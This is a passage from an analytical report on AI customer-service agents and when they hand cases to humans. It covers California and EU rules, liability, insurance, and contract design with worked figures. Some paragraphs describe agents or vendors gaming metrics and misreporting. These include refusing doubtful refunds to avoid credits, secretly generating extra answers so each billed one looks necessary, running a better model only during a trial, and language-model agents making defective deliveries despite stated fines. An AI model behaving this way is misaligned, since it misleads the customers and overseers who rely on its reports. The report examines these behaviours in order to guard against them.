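The main argument for these laws is that a company saves wages by using a chatbot while its customers lose time. A coalition of labour unions told the Senate committee that people lose hours of work over simple problems, and that someone who can't reach a pharmacist could be harmed. Samuel Levine, who heads New York's consumer protection department, said companies had used technology to "stymie refunds". Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) notes that the city drew on the campaign group's research with Columbia Law School. A district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored California's bill, and the union would benefit if companies employed more people to answer customers. That is a reason to examine its claims carefully, although customers can have the same interest.

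Business groups argued mostly about cost and quality. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, predicted high operating and compliance costs that could make services worse and more expensive. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute draft too rigid. The appointment option and the good-faith standard address much of that criticism.

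InternetWorks, an industry group, told the Senate committee that the time limits would push staff to prioritise speed over solving problems. This is plausible when the queue is long, given how the bank's employees responded to their scorecard. But the Act limits waiting time, not the length of the conversation, so a company with enough staff needn't rush anyone. InternetWorks also warned that companies would abandon useful AI tools for static help pages and forums. The final law gives them a small reason to do so, because it sets no 15-minute limit for requests made through a web form.

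In August, the Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) raised a narrower objection, that the bill covered services businesses sell to each other. The final text defines a customer as a natural person and exempts channels meant only for communication between businesses.

The opponents are right that automation has benefits. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that chatbots answer large numbers of routine questions cheaply and at any hour, but it also describes the "chatbot purgatory" of endless automated replies. AB 1609 lets companies use chatbots for every first contact.

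### Reaching a trader in the EU

EU rules on contacting a company differ by industry. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must give customers a phone number and an email address before they buy, so a chatbot can't be the only channel. The shop's contact channels must also let customers reach it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. However, the directive doesn't expressly require a human to reply, so it is less clear whether an AI agent could answer the phone and email too. If the agent could neither resolve a disputed refund nor pass it on, it would be hard to argue that customers could communicate with the shop efficiently.

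Two other laws are more explicit. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, including marketplaces, to offer users a means of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. It doesn't apply to a shop that only sells its own goods. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, and its rules have applied since 19 June 2026. If a bank or insurer uses an online tool such as a chatbot, consumers have the right to a human before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards, but again only if they ask. Neither law sets a deadline like California's.

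### The new EU product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could make vendors directly liable to people harmed by defective agents. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which may include the company that trained the model behind an agent. The liability cap in the vendor's contract with the shop doesn't limit the injured person's claim.

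The directive covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer can't use it if the agent wrongly refuses a refund for the coffee machine. If the agent assures the customer that a machine with a cracked boiler is safe, and it scalds them, they could claim against the vendor, but they would still have to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the injury.

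The directive should therefore lead vendors to make agents stop more often when they discuss safety or can delete personal data, but have almost no effect on ordinary billing disputes. The Benavides verdict against Tesla shows roughly how much an injury case can cost, although American juries can award punitive damages that this directive doesn't provide for. Vendors may respond with defensive warnings, as clinical software suppliers did, but under the directive's recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Handing a question about a cracked boiler to someone who can tell the customer to unplug the machine certainly protects the customer better than a disclaimer, and is likely to protect the vendor better too.

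### Insurance and guarantees

Insurance can make an agent stop for a human less often or more often. If a vendor pays a fixed premium and the insurer covers its mistakes, a wrong answer costs the vendor less, so it has less reason to make the agent stop. If the premium rises after each claim, or the insurer insists on human approval for large payments, the agent will stop more often. It may then stop too often, because the insurer pays for mistakes but not for reviews. Small losses are often below the excess, which is the amount the policyholder has to pay before the insurance starts. With a $1,000 excess, insurance wouldn't change anyone's incentive over a $200 refund.

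Whether insurance covers an agent's mistakes also depends on what triggers a payment. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than initially expected. This can protect a deployer if an agent's accuracy drops after an update. But if an agent was wrong 18% of the time when the policy began and still is, its performance hasn't got worse, so this kind of cover may pay nothing for its mistakes.

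A vendor that compensates the shop for wrong answers has a reason to make the agent stop more often, while one that guarantees a completion rate has a reason to make it stop less often. Suppose the vendor promises to resolve 65% of the shop's 1,000 monthly conversations and to refund all its fees if it falls short. It earns nothing for 649 resolutions and $643.50 for 650. If it is one resolution short near the end of the month, keeping one more doubtful customer away from a person could be worth 650 times the usual fee.

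## Writing a contract that rewards the right number of stops

A guaranteed completion rate discourages handoffs, but other contract terms encourage them. A buyer can use the formula for the vendor's threshold to estimate how large those terms need to be. The vendor in the earlier example charges $0.99 per resolution, collects its fee for half of its agent's wrong answers, and loses $2 on each wrong answer. It earns the most with a threshold of 0.60, but a threshold of 0.80 would minimize the total cost to everyone. At 0.60, its agent handles the 250 conversations in the middle group without a human, which raises the total cost from $4,400 to $4,900.

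### What each change does to the threshold

The shop could audit silent endings and refuse to pay for the wrong answers it finds. It could demand a credit on its bill for each wrong answer. It could also pay for handoffs, or replace part of the resolution fee with a flat monthly fee.

| Contract | Vendor's threshold | Conversations handed over | Vendor's gain from a right answer instead of a handoff | Vendor's gain from a right answer instead of a wrong one |
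|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 0.60 | 150 | $0.99 | $2.50 |
| Audits cut the share of wrong answers that earn a fee to 10% | 0.66 | 150 | $0.99 | $2.89 |
| Credit of $2.46 per wrong answer | 0.80 | 400 | $0.99 | $4.95 |
| Fee of $0.49 per handoff | 0.80 | 400 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Resolution fee of $0.44 plus a flat monthly fee | 0.80 | 400 | $0.44 | $2.22 |

Audits alone don't change what the agent does here. Even if they caught every wrong answer, the threshold would rise only to 0.67, and the agent would still settle the middle group. The audits in the table would save the shop about $37 in fees per 1,000 conversations, less than the cost of reading five transcripts at $8 each.

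The credit raises the vendor's total loss per wrong answer from $2 to about $4.46. The vendor doesn't need to bear the full $40, because its 99 cents and $4.95 in the table have the same one-to-five ratio as the $8 review and the $40 mistake. The other two successful contracts produce that ratio with smaller amounts.

The amounts don't have to be exact. In this example, the vendor hands over the same 400 conversations at any total loss between about $3.47 and $19.30 per wrong answer, or at any handoff fee between 37 and 86 cents. Real conversations vary more smoothly, so a real contract would have less room for error. The effects of the remedies also combine, so a shop that used both the full credit and the full handoff fee would push the threshold to 0.90.

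The shop can't see what a wrong answer costs the vendor, and the $2 is a guess. The handoff fee is much more sensitive to a bad guess than the credit is.

| Vendor's actual loss per wrong answer, before any credit | Threshold with the $2.46 credit | Threshold with the $0.49 handoff fee |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| $1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| $2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $5 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

If mistakes cost the vendor almost nothing, it is still better off when the agent guesses than when it hands off to a human, even if the buyer pays half a resolution fee for each handoff. A buyer who suspects this should start with the credit the vendor owes for mistakes.

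The vendor will prefer the handoff fee, which leaves it about $105 better off per 1,000 conversations than the original contract, mostly because it pays for fewer mistakes. The shop's bill falls slightly, from about $796 to $776, because it no longer pays resolution fees for the middle group. But the shop also has to pay $2,000 for 250 more reviews, which prevent $2,500 of damage. If customers would have borne more than about a fifth of that damage, the shop loses money by asking for the right number of handoffs, even though the contract has fixed the vendor's incentive.

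The credit leaves the vendor about $165 worse off, so the vendor will probably ask for a higher price. If it recovers the money by charging $1.27 per resolution, the threshold falls back to about 0.75, and the agent is close to settling the middle group alone again. The shop should offer a flat monthly payment instead, because a flat payment doesn't depend on whether the agent stops.

### How the remedies can fail

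A credit applies only to the wrong answers somebody finds. Under the improved contract, the agent settles 600 conversations and gets about 30 of them wrong. Grading 5% of the 600 costs $240 at $8 a transcript, almost half of the $500 that the better threshold saves. Grading slightly more than 10% would use up the whole saving. If the shop finds only one wrong answer in 20, the credit for each one found has to be 20 times as large, about $49, to have the same average effect. With a 1% sample, it would have to be about $245. A liability cap might limit a credit that large, or a court might treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

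Credits this large will lead to disputes, and the vendor will sometimes be right. If the shop's graders reject 5% of correct answers, a full audit of the 600 conversations would wrongly count about 28 answers as mistakes, in addition to the 30 real ones. An independent person should therefore decide contested cases, using the order records as well as the transcript.

The shop also notices wrongly paid refunds more easily than wrongly refused ones. If credits depend on what the shop happens to notice, the vendor can avoid owing them by making the agent refuse doubtful requests instead of handing them to a human.

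Fear of penalties can make a vendor too cautious. A product team might overreact to a $49 credit, as players in the call-centre experiment did to a transfer penalty, and send easy conversations to staff. The credits will also vary from month to month. A 5% sample would find no wrong answers in about one month in five and at least four in about one month in fifteen, so a small vendor might raise its price to cover the bad months.

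A handoff fee gives the vendor a reason to hand over conversations just to collect it. With a 49-cent fee, the vendor still earns about 37 cents more on average by letting the agent settle an easy conversation. But if an immediate handoff saves more than 37 cents of computing, the vendor earns the most by handing over every conversation. The shop might also have to pay the fee for customers who ask for a person at once, even though this wouldn't change any of the agent's decisions. A shop that lets the vendor decide when to hand over should therefore pay much less than the 99 cents that Intercom charges for handoffs in Procedures the shop wrote itself.

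A contract needs to treat breakdowns separately. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) models an insurance contract that charges a company for each risky action its agent takes. If the agent produces an instruction that the software can't read, nothing happens, and a careless contract would count this as safe and charge nothing. The company then gains from an unreliable agent whenever the charge it avoids exceeds the value of the lost work plus the cost of the failure. In one test, the model Kimi K2.5 produced unreadable instructions about 36% of the time.

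Chen proposes sending such failures to a person and charging the company a fee at least as large as the average charge it avoided. Broken output triggers the escalation in that contract, rather than the agent's doubt about a case. The same problem could arise in the shop's contract if an agent crashes halfway through a refund and leaves the customer with a member of staff. The agent shouldn't earn the 49 cents in that case, because the payment is meant to reward good judgement.

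A vendor can also appear to follow an agreed rule while defeating its purpose. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies a provider that charges for each answer and has agreed to a rule for when to stop generating more. When the rule requires it to stop, a dishonest provider secretly generates another answer and checks whether the rule would still apply if that answer replaced the last one. The paper proves that the provider can make every extra answer it reports look necessary. A clause such as "hand over after three failed attempts" has a similar weakness if the vendor keeps the only log and decides what counts as an attempt.

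Payments that make the vendor indifferent to handoffs can also weaken its incentive to improve the agent. With the handoff fee, the vendor gains 50 cents instead of 99 when the agent learns to solve a case it used to hand over, though the shop saves an $8 review. The lower resolution fee weakens the incentive slightly more. The credit encourages improvement the most of the three, because it keeps the 99-cent reward and nearly doubles the reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

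### What recent research on AI contracts adds

Economists and computer scientists have started to design contracts for AI services. The work described here helps with three related problems: paying for inspection, dealing with a customer who may leave, and detecting when the vendor has switched to a cheaper model. None of it models an agent's choice to hand a doubtful case to a person whose time costs money, so it can't be used to calculate the right handoff fee.

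*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out when a buyer who can't see which model the provider used should inspect the work more closely after a cheap first signal of its quality. The analysis assumes that the buyer knows how likely each AI model is to produce each result, commits to the terms in advance, and can withhold payment but can't fine the provider.

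In a test with 805 prompts, the first signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only the short answers, paying 47 cents for each good one and 3 cents for each long answer. If a good answer was worth $2 to the buyer, this contract left the buyer 14% better off than the best contract without a second stage. The test used old OpenAI models, so the payments matter less than the method.

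A shop can use the same method to make its audits cheaper. Suppose 200 of the 600 conversations that the agent settled include a refusal or a later contact from the customer, and these contain 25 of the 30 mistakes. Grading 30 of those 200 conversations at random would find almost four mistakes on average, compared with 1.5 if the 30 were drawn from all 600. The shop should still grade a few of the other 400. Otherwise the vendor could avoid credits by making mistakes that don't lead to a refusal or a later contact.

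Saig and colleagues also found a flaw in random inspection. In theory, the buyer can keep lowering the inspection rate and raising the payment it promises when it inspects, until inspection costs almost nothing. The payments then become absurdly large and rare. Credits for wrong answers have the same problem, since auditing one conversation in 1,000 would require a credit of about $2,455. The paper avoids this problem by assuming either that the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate or that an inspection can only reduce the payment. A shop can avoid it by setting a minimum audit rate and a maximum credit.

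Paying graders for accuracy works badly when the agent is usually right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models people who check an AI's work and can save effort by approving everything. In a simple version of the model, a checker must be paid 5 units per correct item to catch half of the AI's errors if the AI is wrong one time in 10, and 50 units if it is wrong one time in 100. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy has to keep growing as the AI improves.

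Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is 10 units, the checker catches half of all errors however good the AI is, and the bonus costs only 0.25 units per item on average. The planted errors have to look natural, because a checker who can recognise them will work hard only on those. A shop could alter the refund date in a few transcripts before giving them to its graders.

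*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies contracts without a fixed end, where "stopping" means that the client leaves. If the client leaves as soon as one task succeeds, a provider that charges per success gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it may prefer the cheaper one. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 3.4 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was only 1.2 times as likely to succeed, so the provider would choose Sonnet. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails if the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid.

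Their solution pays a fixed sum when the client leaves if the results so far are at least as likely with the better model as with the cheaper one. If the two models succeed 61% and 50% of the time, the provider gets the sum after 6 successes in 10 tasks but not after 5. Among contracts that work whenever the client leaves, this one needs the smallest maximum payment. It assumes that the provider chooses between two known options, the client can measure quality at every step, and the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms. For the shop, the lesson is to judge the vendor on its whole record and to settle credits regularly, so that neither side can escape them by leaving.

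Offering an agent's owner a larger share of the result's value can't always get the buyer a better model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, which assumes the buyer can check quality for free, calculates how large that share must be before the owner switches to a better model. In one test on mathematics problems, the owner should switch from a small Llama model to one that costs four times as much per token once its share passes about 37%. An algorithm that learned by trial and error switched at 41%. For another pair of models, the calculated share was 133%, so even the entire value wouldn't have been enough. A shop that cares which model answers its customers should therefore name it in the contract.

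The simulation in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a stopping decision than anything else in this research. A coding agent does the work, and an employee decides whether to deliver it. The employee earns a bonus, which is a share of the value of correct work, and pays a fine for defects that an audit finds. The expected fine equals the damage from a defect, which equals the value of a correct piece of work. The employee delivers only if the chance that the work is correct times the bonus is at least the chance that it is defective times the expected fine.

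With a 10% bonus, the employee has to be 91% sure the work is correct before delivering it. With a 40% bonus, 71% is enough. For everyone together, delivery is worthwhile above 50%, because correct work gains as much as a defect loses. The results show that the employee's extra caution can be costly.

| Rule for delivering work | Correct deliveries a week | Wrong deliveries a week | Firm's weekly profit |
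|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything, no fines | 38.3 | 61.3 | −$14,746 |
| Fines and a 10% bonus | 8.0 | 0.4 | −$848 |
| Fines and a 40% bonus | 19.4 | 2.9 | $275 |
| Deliver if at least 50% sure | 27.3 | 8.0 | $2,865 |

The last rule leaves the employee with only $150 a week after fines, so nobody would willingly follow it under that contract. The $275 profit is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of $1,176 to a profit of $2,161. The simulation assumes that the inspection signal is 80% accurate and that work the employee holds back is lost instead of going to another person. Even so, the result fits the earlier calculation, in which a vendor that owed the full $40 for every wrong answer handed over every conversation.

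Xu and colleagues also told language models playing employees about fines of different sizes. As the stated fine rose from zero to twice the value of a correct solution, the share of defective deliveries on a small set of tasks was 50%, 50%, 60%, 40% and then 30%. Writing a penalty into an agent's instructions is therefore an unreliable way to control it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and proposes measuring the response. A shop can do this by comparing how often the agent stops on similar cases before and after the terms change.

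### Before signing: estimate the costs and run a trial

The shop first needs to know the average cost of a review and of a mistake. Staff can work out the review cost from payroll and queue records, and the mistake cost by adding up the refunds, lost orders and customers' losses in a sample of past mistakes. A range for each is enough to start with. If a review costs $6 to $10 and a mistake $30 to $60, the right threshold lies between 0.67 and 0.90, and the trial should concentrate on cases in that range.

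The simplest trial would randomly assign customers to an agent with a threshold of 0.60 or 0.80 and compare the total costs. The two agents would handle most conversations identically, so the trial would need a lot of data. With the example's numbers, the shop would need about 5,900 conversations in each group for a good chance of detecting the 50-cent difference per conversation.

Randomising only the doubtful cases is much more efficient. The agent acts when its confidence is above 0.90 and hands over to a person when it is below 0.60. In between, software chooses at random whether the agent acts or hands over. About 600 conversations in each group should then be enough, though a shop with 1,000 conversations a month, 250 of them doubtful, would still need almost five months. Returning customers should stay in the same group, and the trial should exclude cases that always need a person,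 such as fraud claims.

Staff then grade every doubtful conversation that the agent settled. Suppose 150 of 600 were wrong. Acting on these cases costs $10 on average, compared with $8 for a review, so the agent should hand them over. The true error rate is probably between 22% and 28%, above the 20% at which the two choices cost the same. If the vendor billed for 75 of the 150 mistakes, then q, the share of mistakes it charges for, is about 0.5.

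The shop can measure needless stops by having the agent write an unsent draft of its own answer before each handoff. Staff settle the case without seeing the draft, and a grader compares it with their answer. The shop should also grade a few conversations in which the agent was confident, in case it was wrong.

The results should show the stopping rate and accuracy side by side for each type of case, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends for tests of language models. Accuracy alone would not distinguish an agent that is right 85% of the time and declines 5% of cases from one that is equally accurate but declines 40%.

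A vendor that knows about the trial may run its best model until the shop signs. The shop can guard against this by continuing to randomise a small share of doubtful cases afterwards.

### What to put in the contract

Combining modest terms is probably safer than relying on one large payment. If audits cut the share of wrong answers that earn a fee to 10%, a handoff fee of 25 cents and an average credit of 81 cents per wrong answer give a threshold of 0.80. The handoff fee is then too small to attract many needless handoffs, and the credit is less frightening. The shop should recalculate both amounts using its own trial results.

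The main clauses would be:

- **Definitions.** The contract defines a resolution, a handoff and a wrong answer. The vendor can't change the definitions without the shop's consent.
- **Clawback.** The vendor returns its fee if the shop shows within 60 days that an answer was wrong, whichever channel the customer used to complain. If 8% of a random sample of resolutions were wrong, the shop takes 8% off the whole month's resolution fees.
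- **Credits.** The vendor pays a fixed credit for each wrong answer in the audit sample, up to a monthly maximum that is separate from the general liability cap.
- **Handoff fee.** The shop pays only if the agent passes on a useful summary. It pays nothing for breakdowns, requests for a person, or handoffs that an audit finds needless.
- **Audit rights.** The shop chooses the sample and gets the full logs and confidence scores. An independent reviewer settles disputes.
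- **Control.** The shop can change the threshold and add escalation rules at no charge. The contract sets no minimum completion rate.
- **Changes and exit.** The vendor names the model and gives 30 days' notice before replacing it or changing a default setting. The shop can leave without losing credits it has already earned.

A small shop may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only buyers with enough market power may be able to negotiate payment by outcome. The shop can still compare vendors on these points and use any escalation rules they offer for free.

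### After signing: keep control and review the terms

If the shop sets the threshold itself, the vendor can no longer change it to make the agent stop less often. But the vendor can still affect how often the agent stops through the confidence scores, and a new model may inflate those scores by accident. The shop should therefore repeat its calibration check after every update. It should also apply the threshold in its own software where possible, so that a change in the vendor's default settings doesn't override it.

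When staffing changes, the payments should change along with the threshold. If a long queue lowers the right threshold to 0.725, and the other original terms stay the same, a handoff fee of about 30 cents is enough instead of 49 cents, or a credit of about $1.10 instead of $2.46. A shop that kept paying the old amounts would encourage handoffs that its staff no longer had time for. The contract can avoid a full renegotiation by listing two sets of payments, one for normal weeks and one for weeks when the average wait exceeds an agreed limit.

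A better model leaves the right threshold at 0.80 but changes how many conversations fall below it. Suppose an update raises the agent's accuracy in the middle group from 75% to 90%. The agent should now settle those 250 conversations alone, and the right stopping rate drops from 40% to 15%. If the contract had fixed the rate at 40%, the shop would pay $2,000 a month to review those conversations and prevent only $1,000 of damage.
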